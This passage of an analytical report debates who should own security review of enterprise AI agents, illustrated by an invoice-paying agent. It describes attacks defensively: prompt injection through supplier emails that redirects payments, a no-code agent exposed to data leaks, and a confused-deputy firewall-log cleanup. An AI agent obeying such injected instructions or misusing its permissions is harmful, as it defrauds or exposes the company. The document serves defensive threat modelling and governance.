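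Omar Khawaja, field CISO at the data company Databricks, is less confident in existing methods. He points out in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) that existing controls are designed for static assets, whereas AI components change constantly.

### Adapting the review process

Microsoft has extended its Security Development Lifecycle to AI rather than replacing it. The company has required this set of security practices for building software since 2004. In February 2026, Microsoft listed six areas of guidance for AI: threat modelling, observability, protection of memory, agent identity and access, model publishing, and shutdown mechanisms (Microsoft, 2026).

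The intake form determines how much scrutiny a proposal gets. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes a classification tree that Rafael Cavalcanti built at the bank Bradesco. It sorts uses of AI by whether they involve personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay in the loop. Each of the eight combinations leads to a risk level and a set of controls.

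These questions would not be enough for the invoice agent, because none of them covers whether strangers can write to its inputs or whether it can make payments. The form could cover both with questions about the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. It should also record the agent owner's name, the tools the agent can call and the account it will use. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) advises companies to document each agent's intent and scope as well.

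The review template needs more work. A conventional template includes a diagram of components and data flows. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds the steps that assemble the model's input, including what the system retrieves, what it remembers and how it transforms each piece. For the invoice agent, this would reveal the supplier record that contains text copied from an email. The template should also show where a person must approve an action, how the system enforces that, and which actions the agent must never take.

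Zunger divides what can go wrong into security attacks, malfunctions and deliberate misuse. The malfunctions he lists include an AI system making legally binding commitments on the company's behalf, as the invoice agent would if it renewed a contract. A template that covers only attackers would omit this kind of malfunction.

Many templates rank threats by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft's guidance recommends ranking by impact alone and using likelihood to choose the response, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global service. That reasoning is weaker for an internal agent. The invoice agent makes 10,000 payments a year (40 a day over 250 working days), so a one-in-a-million fault would occur about once a century. But impact should still come first for attacks, because a thief who finds an email that works will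 send it again, which makes the success rate in ordinary use a poor measure of the risk.

Approval criteria also have to change so that the reviewer asks for proof that a successful attack would do limited damage. The table below applies one possible set of criteria to the company's first design.

| Criterion | Evidence the reviewer asks for | The invoice agent's first design |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can access only what its task requires | Each permission matched to part of the task | Fails, because it can read employment contracts |
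| An independent control stands between untrusted text and any consequential action | A harmful request sent directly to the database, without the model | Fails, because the database accepts a new bank account |
| A person approves high-impact actions in advance | The rule, enforced outside the agent | Fails, because it makes payments alone |
| Responders can stop the agent and revoke its access | The time this took in a drill | Unknown until the company runs a drill |
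| Investigators can trace every action | Logs that the agent cannot change | Unknown until testers check the logs |
| The risk owners accept what remains | A signature beside each remaining risk | Fails, because the payments team approved €5,000 and nobody accepted €200,000 |

A supplier's assurances should not count as evidence on their own. In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), security executives say that businesses can no longer assume an AI provider's built-in safeguards will meet their needs. Some of these executives sell additional safeguards, but the company can itself run most of the tests in the table.

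Approval can also come in stages. The six agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy gradually and reducing them after failures. The invoice agent could spend its first months preparing payments for a clerk to release. Reimagine 2026, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) report that Markovic covers, compares this to "probation for a new hire". But months of good work on genuine invoices don't show whether the agent can resist a thief.

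### Knowledge of the business task

Critics object that a security engineer doesn't know enough about paying suppliers to judge an agent that does it. An engineer trying to prevent duplicate payments might allow only one payment per purchase order, which would block later payments to every supplier that bills in instalments. The engineer may also not know how often suppliers change banks, and so couldn't tell when a queue of requests to change bank details looks suspicious.

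Microsoft's own publications support the objection. In its February post, Microsoft acknowledges that AI risks often originate in business processes and in the design of what users see, which its security process has historically not covered. Its threat-modelling guidance says engineering, product and design share responsibility for the work. ADAPT, an Australian research and advisory firm, warns that some organisations wrongly classify AI as a security problem and leave the CISO accountable by default.

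Supporters can reply that the security team does not need to know everything in the review to run it. Deloitte recommends that each significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner. A map of decision rights specifies who can approve deployment, who can pause the system and whom to consult. The CISO helps define controls and escalation rules "without becoming the default owner of the business outcome". For the invoice agent, the accounts team would describe the task and correct the engineer's rule about instalments. The security team would test the controls and could refuse the launch, and the head of finance would accept the remaining losses.

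Some companies already work in a similar way. Barry Hensley, chief security officer of the insurance broker Brown & Brown, has made publishing an AI security framework his top priority for 2026, according to CyberMaterial. His team assesses risks with AI engineers through a governance working group. The consultancy Cherry Bekaert gives the CISO AI security and threat modelling, while a chief AI officer handles strategy and deployment and a chief compliance officer handles regulation.

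This reply works, but it reduces what the security team owns. Of the five jobs that people call owning the review, the team would keep the launch decision and lead the analysis, while others would still accept the risks and make most repairs. The reply also depends on the accounts team giving the review enough time. If accounts sends someone who has never handled an invoice, the security team will approve an agent that is well protected but does the wrong task.

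### Too few reviewers

The shortage of staff is a harder objection to answer. AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations for Reimagine 2026. Some of these organisations still apply reviews designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. Reimagine 2026 calls this "pushing it underground". Slow reviews can therefore lead to shadow agents. AWS sells AI services and benefits from faster approval, but its explanation of why teams skip review is plausible. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, also lists resource constraints among the pressures on CISOs' strategies. Microsoft concedes that new tools, model updates and changing agent behaviour outpace traditional reviews, so the work must continue after the first approval.

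The usual reply is to save reviewers for the agents that need them. Tony Rice, of Microsoft's Office of the CISO, describes combining automated controls, secure defaults and human review. Microsoft advises keeping an accurate inventory, automating assurance and reserving human-led reviews for the most critical systems. An agent that only searches public product manuals and cannot send anything outside the company could pass with a checklist and an automated permissions check. A security engineer would review the invoice agent. The security team could also publish approved designs, such as a payment agent that needs a clerk's approval for every transfer. Developers who use one would then only have to explain where they depart from it.

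This kind of sorting relies on accurate answers on the intake form, but the people who fill it in want quick approval. Automated checks can catch false answers about permissions more easily than those about purpose. An agent that looks safe can also become part of a dangerous chain if another agent trusts its output, so the inventory also has to record connections between agents.

Some companies may not have a CISO to own the security review. In Deloitte's survey of 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, 49% said their organisation had a CISO role in 2026, up from 31% in 2023. The others may have a security team under another executive, who may lack the authority to refuse a launch. Even a well-staffed CISO can keep up only by letting low-risk agents launch without a security engineer reviewing them, which leaves most of the review of those agents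 to the people who deploy them.

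## The case for the team that deploys the agent

For every agent, a company could require the team that wants it and will run it to make the threat model and own the risk. For the invoice agent, this is the accounts team, working with the developers who built it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by practitioners, answers the question of who should do threat modelling with "You. Everyone.", meaning anyone who cares about the security, safety or privacy of their own system. That supports having the accounts team make the model, but it leaves open who may approve it.

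### What the deploying team knows

Suppose the company is disputing faulty goods with a supplier, and the clerks are holding back payment until replacements arrive. The supplier's invoice matches an approved purchase order, the bank account is right and the amount is within the limit, so the agent would pay it. None of the eight controls in the worked threat model would stop the payment. Accounts clerks deal with disputes every month, but a security engineer might never think to ask about them.

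The accounts team also gains from the agent, so it has a reason to approve too often. But if losses come out of its own budget, it has to weigh them against the savings. Security staff take the blame for a fraud but get little credit for hours saved, so they have a reason to refuse too often.

The team can also act quickly. If something looks wrong, the agent's developers can remove its payment tool within the hour. But they could apply only one of the eight controls themselves, so they would still need other teams to make the agent safe to run.

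Having the deploying team do the review is also practical. About half of the large organisations in Deloitte's survey have no CISO, but every agent has somebody who set it up. Some teams skip review because they would have to wait for a security engineer, and a review inside the team avoids that wait.

### Champions, self-service forms and spot checks

Under this arrangement, each agent has a named agent owner, who completes a threat model on a standard form. A security champion, a team member with some security training, checks it. A central security team writes the criteria, reviews any agent that exceeds them and checks a sample of the rest.

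AWS runs a similar programme for its own products and calls its champions Security Guardians. It started the programme because its product teams were growing faster than the group of security engineers reviewing every launch. Guardians are volunteer developers who start threat modelling early and are the first to check everything their team submits for review, including the threat model. The product team remains accountable for the product's security. AWS reported that reviews had 22.5% fewer medium- and high-severity findings and took about 26.9% less time.

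AWS did not explain how it made this comparison. Reviewers may have had fewer findings because Guardians got faults fixed earlier, or because they spent a quarter less time looking. Volunteers may also come from teams that already took security seriously. In its advice to customers, *SEC11-BP08 Build a program that embeds security ownership in workload teams*, AWS calls it a mistake to leave all security design decisions to a security team, but rates the risk of having no such programme as low.

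Spot checks are better at measuring the quality of reviews than at catching dangerous agents. Suppose teams have reviewed 200 of their own agents and made serious mistakes in ten of the reviews. If the central team checks 20 at random, it has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. But on average it will find only one of the ten (10 × 20/200), and the other nine agents will keep running. Any agent that can take consequential actions therefore needs its own check.

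### What happened when development teams tried it

Cruzes, Jaatun and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges and Experiences with Applying Microsoft Threat Modeling in Agile Development Projects*, observed eight threat modelling sessions at a company with fewer than 100 employees that makes transport software. Its five product teams were new to threat modelling, and each had recently gained a security champion. The teams listed what needed protecting, drew data-flow diagrams and applied STRIDE, with some spending more than ten hours on a diagram. A security expert from the research group ran the meetings, and the researchers concluded that teams need such a person. The researchers later asked the champions to write up the threats as risks. The champions were uneasy about this, and sometimes had to be asked many times.

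One failure that matters a great deal for agents was a meeting the researchers organised to find problems that one product could cause for another. They struggled to structure it, choose a model of the combined system and decide whom to invite, and they never found a satisfactory solution. The invoice agent, with its five connections, needs this kind of meeting. Despite the failures, the company saw enough benefit to keep threat modelling.

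Larger organisations have had similar trouble. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 security specialists at seven organisations with thousands of employees each. Development teams usually started the threat modelling and were responsible for acting on the results, while someone from the security team guided the session. Participants valued this partly because developers learned to think about threats, which they would not do if the security team worked alone. But one said that teams could manage everything except the "last 5%" that a security expert sees, and another didn't expect teams to work independently any time soon.

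Some security teams had too few people to guide every development team. Giving the work to the deploying team eases that shortage but does not end it. Whether anyone acted on the findings depended on the priorities of the product owner, who decides what a team works on next. One product owner did not consider the findings "exciting enough right now". A participant also warned against assuming that another team will deal with a problem. The five teams around the invoice agent made that assumption and missed the redirected payment.

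All 13 participants worked in security, and most promoted threat modelling within their organisations, so developers might give a different account of how much help they need. Both studies also predate the spread of AI agents in companies. But shortages of expertise and time have little to do with the kind of software being built, so teams that deploy agents will probably face both.

Better tools might fill some of the gap. The Dutch participants found existing tools hard to use because they required a lot of technical detail and took expertise to interpret. A language model could now draft a threat model from a plain description. However, *LLMs in DevSecOps* (2026), a review of research on language models in secure software development, found only three studies on threat modelling and planning among the 21 it covered. Those three tested few kinds of system, so there is little evidence that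 a team without an expert could rely on such a draft.

Appointing a security champion does not solve the problem either. *Security Champions Without Support* (Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues, 2023) followed five development teams at a large e-commerce company that appointed champions. The teams differed widely in how far they adopted secure practices, and interviewees in 15 interviews said that champions lacked support from management and the company's security experts. *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects* (Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 73 champions at the Norwegian software company Visma and found problems with onboarding and training. Volunteers and assigned champions also had different motives and described their tasks differently. If the head of finance appoints a clerk as champion the week before launch, the clerk is unlikely to do what an AWS volunteer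 does.

### Owners and sponsors in Microsoft Entra

Entra is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access, and its Agent ID feature gives agents their own accounts. Microsoft defines three roles for people associated with an agent.

| Role | Usual holder | Required? | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Developer or IT administrator | No | Change settings and credentials; disable, re-enable or permanently delete the agent |
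| Sponsor | Business owner, product manager or team lead | Yes, when someone creates the agent | Request access; disable the agent; delete it in a way that others can undo |
| Manager | The person the agent reports to | No | Request access for the agent's user account |

In Microsoft Entra, the person most companies would call the agent's owner is the "sponsor". The "owner" is a technical administrator, which can be a person or another program.

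Under Microsoft's revised rules, a sponsor can disable an agent but cannot re-enable it, according to Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks changes to the documentation. This suits a deploying team well because the head of accounts, for example, can stop a suspicious agent without understanding how it works, and someone with technical knowledge then has to re-enable it.

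An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, and if a group is the sponsor, every member has a sponsor's powers. That helps when one sponsor is on holiday, but a company with dozens of sponsors for one agent has no single person to hold accountable. None of the three roles involves approving a threat model or accepting a loss, so the company has to record those decisions elsewhere.

When a sponsor leaves, sponsorship passes automatically to their manager, according to Microsoft. A company can set up emails that warn the manager and any co-sponsors, but without them the transfer is silent (*Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*). The invoice agent could then keep making payments although the person now accountable for it has never heard of it.

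The transfer can also fail. Semperis, which sells tools for finding such problems, describes how an agent can lose its sponsor when an administrator deletes the sponsor's account. Entra's overview page counts these agents. If the administrator only disables the account, the agent still appears to have a sponsor, so the overview page doesn't count it. A company can find both kinds of agent by comparing its list of sponsors with its list of current employees.

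Setting an end date on an agent's access is a useful safeguard against abandoned agents. Entra reminds the sponsor as the date approaches, and the access lapses if the sponsor does nothing. But a new sponsor who doesn't know what the agent does may extend the access just to avoid breaking something. A change of sponsor should therefore trigger a re-review, even if the software hasn't changed.

### Agents built by employees without engineering training

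The case for the deploying team is weakest when the team has no developers. Suppose an accounts clerk uses Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for building agents without writing code, to build an agent that tells suppliers when they will be paid. The clerk connects it to the supplier inbox and a spreadsheet of all unpaid invoices, and lets it send replies. The agent now has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and a way to send that data out. Instructions in a stranger's email could make it reveal what the company owes another supplier. The clerk knows the task well but may never have heard of this kind of attack, called prompt injection.

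The clerk may also be the agent's sponsor, the person recorded as accountable for it. Simform, a company that writes about governing such agents, points out that whoever builds an agent becomes its sponsor by default. Microsoft documents no Copilot Studio setting for choosing a different default sponsor across the organisation. The clerk's company can change the sponsor afterwards, and Microsoft expects the sponsors of published agents to come from the teams that use them. Until it does, a clerk with no budget is accountable for an agent that can leak the company's prices.

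A self-service form can still work if it relies on facts the clerk knows and leaves the security judgement to the people who wrote it.

| Question on the form | The clerk's answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone outside the company write something the agent reads? | Yes, suppliers send the emails | A stranger can try to steer the agent |
| Can the agent see anything that one supplier should not know about another? | Yes, the spreadsheet lists every unpaid invoice | There is private data to steal |
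| Does anything leave the company before a person has read it? | Yes, the replies | The agent can send the data out |

An agent with three yes answers on the form goes to a security engineer for review. The clerk could avoid the wait by choosing a design that the central security team has already approved, such as an agent that looks up only the invoices of the supplier who wrote in and drafts a reply for a clerk to send. In that case the deploying team contributes to the threat model but doesn't really make it, because the security team has done most of the analysis in advance. The form also doesn't help if a clerk never fills it in.

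### Whether a team may approve its own risk

If the accounts team has promised savings by the end of the quarter, it's a poor judge of whether its agent is safe enough to launch, even if everyone on the team is honest. In the Dutch organisations, threat modelling results went unused mainly because teams had too much else to do. Cruzes and colleagues also noticed that finding no threats in a session could give a team a false sense of security. A team that approves its own threat model has no outsider to question that result.

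One answer is to let the team do the analysis and have someone else approve the launch. According to AWS, its product teams make the threat model and remain accountable, but a security reviewer makes the "go or no-go decision" on every release. The Guardians programme is therefore evidence for sharing the work, but not for letting teams approve their own launches. Entra allows a similar split for access, because a sponsor's request goes to approvers the company has designated. This split achieves little if the company designates the sponsor's own manager.

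A team can reasonably approve its own agent if the agent only searches public manuals, since the harm a second opinion would prevent probably wouldn't justify the effort, but the invoice agent needs approval from someone outside the team.

A reviewer's approval still doesn't settle who accepts the remaining risks. In the worked threat model, three of the eight belonged to people outside finance. If the accounts team accepted all eight because it runs the agent, it would be accepting losses on behalf of departments that get none of the savings. The heads of procurement and IT have to sign for their own risks, and someone has to make sure they are asked.

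## The case for a specialist role or a review board

Getting the heads of finance, procurement and IT to sign for their own risks is a separate job, and whoever does it must also notice when teams' aims conflict. For example, fraud investigators want to keep every email the invoice agent has read, while privacy lawyers want to delete personal data after 30 days. Clearing the agent's memory after each invoice protects the next payment but may destroy evidence of an attack. Each team is right about its own subject, but none has the authority to settle these conflicts. A company could appoint a specialist to look at the whole agent, set up a board where the teams decide together, or do both.

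### Why one agent needs several kinds of expertise

The ten risks in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) fall to many professions. Hidden text that redirects an agent is a problem of model behaviour. Leaked credentials fall to the identity team, and tools that run unexpected code fall to application security. Tampered components arrive through suppliers. Another risk is that people approve a harmful action because the agent explained it confidently, which better staff training might prevent. There are also legal questions, such as whether the company is bound when the invoice agent renews a subscription.

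One attack can involve several of these fields without looking wrong in any of them. In the redirected payment example, a mail specialist would see an ordinary email, a database administrator would see an authorised edit, and a payments engineer would see a transfer within the limit.

Seven teams control the agent's defences. Comparing assumptions between every pair of teams would take 21 conversations, and nobody would be responsible for arranging them. A specialist who talks to each team would need seven conversations.

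AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* reports that AI governance often falls to staff who already handle privacy, security and data governance, and that the line between privacy and AI governance is unclear.

A specialist can work inside the security team and use its ordinary process, so the role does not require the separate discipline for AI that the agencies behind the joint guidance oppose. A CISO could object that an experienced security engineer can coordinate seven teams, but the more important question is whether reviewing agents is anyone's main job.

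### Four jobs and what each may decide

The SANS Institute, a security training company, has mapped ten AI security roles and found that employers hire for four of them by title: AI security engineer, red-team engineer (who attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses), governance and risk lead, and security architect. Titles and duties vary, so the table shows one workable way to divide the tasks at a large company.

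| Role | Main tasks | Skills | Reports to | May decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI security architect | Trace attack paths through the whole system and choose where controls go | Security design, identity, how models use tools | CISO | Whether a design is ready for launch review |
| AI security engineer | Build and maintain controls, such as limits on tool calls | Programming, access control, cloud systems | Head of security engineering | How to build a control, but not whether to drop it |
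| AI red-team lead | Attack the agent and its controls before launch and after major changes | Penetration testing, prompt injection | CISO | What to test and whether a repair works |
| Head of AI governance | Keep the inventory of agents, write policy and run the review board | Law, risk management, a working knowledge of AI | Head of legal, privacy or risk | Which agents need a full review |

The red-team lead should not report to the architect, because the architect would then be judging attacks on their own design. None of the four should accept a risk on another department's behalf.

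AI governance often sits outside the security team. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which 22% of organisations gave primary responsibility for AI governance to privacy, 22% to legal and compliance, 17% to IT and only 5% to security. The data are from spring 2024, before most companies had agents, but the team where governance started still matters because privacy teams commonly add AI questions to their existing forms. Such a form could raise few concerns about the invoice agent, since a company's bank account number usually isn't personal data. A head of governance with a privacy background therefore needs an architect's help to find the redirected payment.

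People with the right mix of skills are scarce and expensive. In a Cisco survey cited in SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026), the skills employers most struggled to find in junior candidates were hands-on experience with AI agents (49%) and technical depth in security (48%). ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* cites SANS salary figures of about $185,000 a year for an AI security engineer, up to $220,000 for a red-team specialist and $240,000 for a governance lead.

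An engineer's annual pay is therefore of the same order as the €200,000 the invoice agent could lose in a day. A company with one such agent would do better to lower its payment limits than to hire an engineer. A company with 50 agents could justify the salary more easily, because the engineer can reuse many controls across them. Sentinella and colleagues expect smaller companies to look for one person who can cover several of these areas.

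### How many of these jobs exist

Employers are hiring for these jobs, but the jobs are hard to count. SANS Institute's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026) reports that 34% of surveyed organisations had created or filled a post for an AI security specialist, 32% for an AI security engineer, 30% for an AI governance analyst and 23% for an AI red-team specialist. The survey's list of roles did not include AI security architect.

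The SANS figures are probably shares of everyone who answered the question, because 28% answered "none". SC Media reads them that way and reports that 72% of organisations created or filled at least one AI security role. SANS itself describes them as shares of organisations that were adding roles. The survey's wording may also cover existing employees who got a new title. Most of the 947 respondents were security leaders, and SANS sells training for the jobs it counts.

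Counts of AI security job postings conflict. In March, SANS's chief of research found more than 2,500 open postings for AI security engineers, according to SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026). By October, SANS's own tracker showed businesses seeking "hundreds" of AI security specialists, according to Geller's *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (2026). The two counts probably used different methods, since demand is unlikely to have fallen that far in seven months.

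Both numbers are small compared with the whole profession. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 security job postings in the United States in nine months, down 26.4% from the same months of 2025. New AI job titles are appearing while overall security hiring shrinks, at least in that country.

Many employers are adding AI duties to existing jobs. SANS Institute writes of the AI security job market that "most of it does not look like a new job". Five of the ten roles it lists are existing ones, such as incident responder or penetration tester, with AI duties added to the advertisement. SC Media reports that the share of security postings in the G7 countries that ask for AI skills rose from 14.2% to 28.5% in a year. CyberSN found no such rise in the United States, where 14.6% of postings mentioned AI, slightly less than a year earlier. But the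 share rose by 4.8 percentage points, to 23.3%, among jobs that involve testing systems by attacking them.

The NICE framework, the US government's standard vocabulary for security jobs, also treats AI security as something that people in many jobs should know. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) makes it a "competency area" with 70 statements of knowledge and 20 of skill, rather than a work role with tasks of its own. The next update, *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), added a work role, but for supply chain risk. This is weak evidence against an AI security profession, because DevSecOps, the practice of building security into software development and operations, is also listed as a competency area, and CyberSN counted 24,317 job postings for it, about a tenth of its total.

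AI governance roles grew 17% in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). JD Supra's *The State of AI* reports that 38.5% of companies in an executive survey had a chief AI officer or equivalent, up from 33.1% a year earlier. However, a chief AI officer may have little to do with security and may be under pressure to launch agents.

Other job titles are still mostly predictions. Geller describes jobs fighting AI deepfakes and overseeing the move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break as "on the horizon", although ITPro reports that the SANS Institute has found a few advertisements for deepfake specialists. An earlier SANS guide listed a "Quantum-AI Security Specialist" and marked the role as emerging. A company that has an invoice agent to review this year does not need to wait for these roles.

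### The toolkit from more than 30 CISOs

Some security executives have proposed a governance team instead of a single specialist. SC Media's *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* reports that more than 30 CISOs met weekly in early 2026 to work out how companies can adopt agents safely. They met through the CyberRisk Collaborative, a membership organisation. The public part of their work, CyberRisk Alliance's *Agentic AI Executive Reporting Toolkit* (2026), came out in July and sets out a 90-day plan.

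| Days | Governance | Controls and use |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | Write a charter, form a governance team, define risk tiers and draft a policy on acceptable use | Make an inventory of current AI use and choose candidates for pilots |
| 31–60 | Finalise the review process and train staff according to their roles | Set requirements for security controls, logging, identity and access, then begin controlled pilots |
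| 61–90 | Review the pilots, approve the first production uses and report to executives | Connect monitoring to the security operations centre and rehearse an incident |

The CISOs want every agent to have an owner, permissions, logs and accountability. More autonomous agents would need stronger approval, closer monitoring and better ways to reverse their actions. Business teams would get "a clear path to safe experimentation, not vague restrictions". Under this plan, the invoice agent might become a pilot candidate in the first month, prepare payments for a clerk to release in the second, and be considered for approval in the third.

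The plan is less definite about authority. It includes a governance team and a review process but does not specify who sits on the team, who approves an agent for production or who may stop one. It lists "Who owns those risks?" among the questions executives should be able to answer, so each company has to decide for itself. Templates for human approval and a "kill switch" are available only to subscribers.

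The timetable also suits new agents better than existing ones. If the inventory in the first month turns up an agent that already pays suppliers, the company can't wait until the third month to decide whether it should be running. Someone needs the power to restrict it at once, before the review process exists.

### How a review board works

A review board has members from departments such as security, identity, finance, legal, privacy and procurement. Before it meets, the architect and the deploying team make the threat model, and the red team tests the controls. Members receive the remaining attack paths, the test results and the names of the people who would accept each risk. The board then approves the agent, with or without conditions, or refuses it. The deploying team answers questions but should not vote.

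Many companies use a responsibility chart, which usually names the people responsible for doing the work, the one person accountable for the result, the people the company must consult first, and those it informs afterwards. Deloitte recommends one accountable owner even when several departments help manage a use of AI. A chart for the invoice agent could look like this:

| Decision or task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
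|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the threat model | Architect and accounts team | Architect | Teams that run the five connected systems | Board |
| Approve the launch | Board | Chair of the board | Red-team lead and risk owners | Accounts team and incident responders |
| Accept a remaining risk | The risk owner | Head of finance, procurement or IT, each for their own risks | Architect | Board |
| Repair a fault | Team that runs the faulty system | Head of that team | Architect | Agent owner |
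| Stop the agent in an emergency | Incident responder on duty | Incident responder on duty | Nobody | Agent owner and chair |
| Restart it | The agent's developers | Chair of the board | Architect and risk owners | Accounts team |

An emergency stop needs no meeting because the agent could make its full 40 payments while the members were arranging one. Restarting is deliberately slower. Under the chart, any of the three heads can also block the launch by refusing to accept a risk, even if the rest of the board is in favour.

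### How boards fail

If the board meets every two weeks and can examine four agents properly at each meeting, it can handle 104 agents a year. If teams propose 150, the board will end the year with 46 still waiting, and the last of them will wait about 23 weeks. Some teams will stop seeking approval long before that. Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report*, based on a survey of 200 technical leaders and practitioners, lists centralised approval boards among the arrangements that cannot keep pace with how companies use AI. Zapier sells automation software and would benefit from lighter approval, but the calculation above supports its claim.

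The board, like a security team, can reserve its time for agents that take consequential actions. If those make up 30 of the 150, it has one or two to examine at each meeting. The architect can approve any others that follow an accepted design. Changes to existing agents need the same sorting, or they will fill the agenda again.

Board members can also each assume that someone else did the checking. The finance member may assume that security tested the supplier database, while the security member assumes that finance checked how staff confirm a new bank account. Both vote in favour, and if a fraud follows, nobody can say whose mistake it was. This is why the chair is listed in the chart as accountable for the launch. A board whose chair makes the final decision works much like a single executive with good advisers. If the chair is the CISO, the arrangement is close to a review owned by the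 security team.

The people named as owners also need to know what to do when something goes wrong. Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) found that companies can usually name an owner for AI risk, but that few are clear about what follows an incident. Deloitte advises companies to rehearse situations such as a prompt injection attack or an unauthorised action by an agent. It also suggests measuring how long it takes to revoke an agent's access. A rehearsal on a Saturday would show whether the responder on duty can stop the invoice agent without calling the chair.

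A lack of technical depth is harder to notice, because a board without it can still run smoothly. Its members might be satisfied to read that a person approves every change to a supplier's bank details. Even if that is true, a fraudster can still redirect a payment if the approver checks the change by calling a phone number that the agent has already altered. A lawyer or procurement manager can't be expected to think of that, but they can insist that the red team try to redirect a payment and report what happened. If the board receives only a summary from the team that wants to launch, its review delays the launch and provides little protection.

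A company that can't afford both an architect and a review board should probably start with the architect. A board alone would have nobody to find the risks that lie between its members' departments, while an architect can find them and take each one to the person who has authority over it. The company should also have a second person who can do the work, so that launches don't have to wait when the architect is on holiday.

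### What happened to the jobs that cloud computing created

Companies faced a similar choice when they moved from their own data centres to rented cloud services. A developer could now create a database in minutes, and one wrong setting could expose it to the internet. Preventing that took knowledge of networks, identity and software, which many companies had split between separate teams. Some hired cloud security architects. Others set up cloud centres of excellence, central groups that wrote standards and helped other teams follow them.

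The role of cloud security architect has lasted. The SANS Institute still presents it as a step in a security career, responsible for strategy and for designs that span several cloud providers, and believes demand for these architects is growing. SANS also sells cloud training, so its opinion about demand is weaker evidence than the job's survival under its own name.

The centres of excellence have a more mixed record, and reliable counts are hard to find. Some companies closed theirs once product teams had learned to manage cloud systems. Others turned them into permanent teams that run shared platforms, with the standards built into the software developers use. Both groups needed fewer meetings to approve each project, which had been one of the centres' aims.

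Supporters of DevSecOps wanted to spread security work among everyone who builds and runs software, and NIST defines it in terms of security as "a shared responsibility". Employers still advertise for specialists in large numbers, apparently because sharing the work created a need for people to build the tools and help others use them. The chief data officer has also become a standard post. JD Supra reports that 90% of companies in the executive survey have one, and nearly 70% describe the role as successful and well established, up from 47.6% the year before.

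People still talk about most of these cases because the jobs survived, so they may make new roles look more durable than they are. But they suggest that AI security architects and engineers will probably last longer than boards that approve every agent. Once the supplier database holds all changes to bank details for human approval, whichever agent requests them, the board doesn't need to discuss that control again, but the architect still has to work out what happens when the next agent is connected to a system without it.

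## The case for platform teams, identity teams and suppliers

A company can save the architect some of that work by sending every agent's requests through the same controls. Large companies often have a platform team, which runs shared infrastructure for other teams to build on, and an identity team, which manages accounts and access. Suppliers also run some of that infrastructure. People who want the review to concentrate on these shared systems argue that reviewers can examine a control once and have it apply to every agent.

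Suppose a company has 50 agents with five connections each. Reviewers who assess each agent separately have to check 250 connections. The company could instead install a gateway, a program between the agents and their tools that checks each call. Reviewers would test once that the gateway blocks payments over a limit. For each new agent, they would only check which rules apply and whether those rules suit its task.

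In *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, AWS warns that managing tool access separately for each agent creates "an unmanageable combinatorial explosion". It recommends a "security box" around the agent, meaning fixed rules that hold even if an attacker manipulates the model. AWS sells a product for this, AgentCore, but the reasoning applies to any gateway.

A gateway can also make review compulsory, whereas a security team, a deploying team or a review board has to rely on somebody asking for one. If the payment system accepts requests only from the gateway, and the gateway blocks unregistered agents, a shadow agent can't pay anyone. But the company first has to close the direct routes to its systems. Aurelius and Vitruvius (2026) warn in *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks* that agents running outside the managed platform bypass all its controls. A clerk could still give an agent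 their password for the supplier database.

### How the shared controls work

*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), follows an invoice agent through the whole process. CoSAI is an industry project, and the document's contributors work for companies such as IBM, Google, Amazon and Intel.

The identity team first gives the agent its own account and records its version, owner and level of risk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that never change or that several agents share, and then pose as a trusted agent.

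The next step is to give the agent a separate credential for each task. When a clerk signs in and asks the agent to process some invoices, for example, the agent receives a token that names both the clerk and itself. It exchanges that token for narrower credentials, one for each system, that expire within minutes. A thief can use a permanent key until the company notices, but can use a credential for a single payment only to make that payment.

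Naming both the user and the agent on the token helps with the confused deputy problem. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a malicious insider who asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT group. A log server that checked both names could refuse the cleanup. But this doesn't help against instructions in a stranger's email, because the token names the honest clerk who started the work, not the stranger.

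When the agent calls a tool, the gateway looks it up in the tool registry and blocks anything that isn't listed. Aurelius and Vitruvius recommend that each entry include the tool's risk rating, data sensitivity and approved uses, as well as its owner and the agents that may call it.

The gateway then checks the details of the call. CoSAI gives a sample rule that allows a payment if:

- the agent is the invoice agent;
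- it is acting for an accounts-payable analyst;
- the amount is no more than 5,000;
- the supplier is on the approved list;
- the risk score is below 70.

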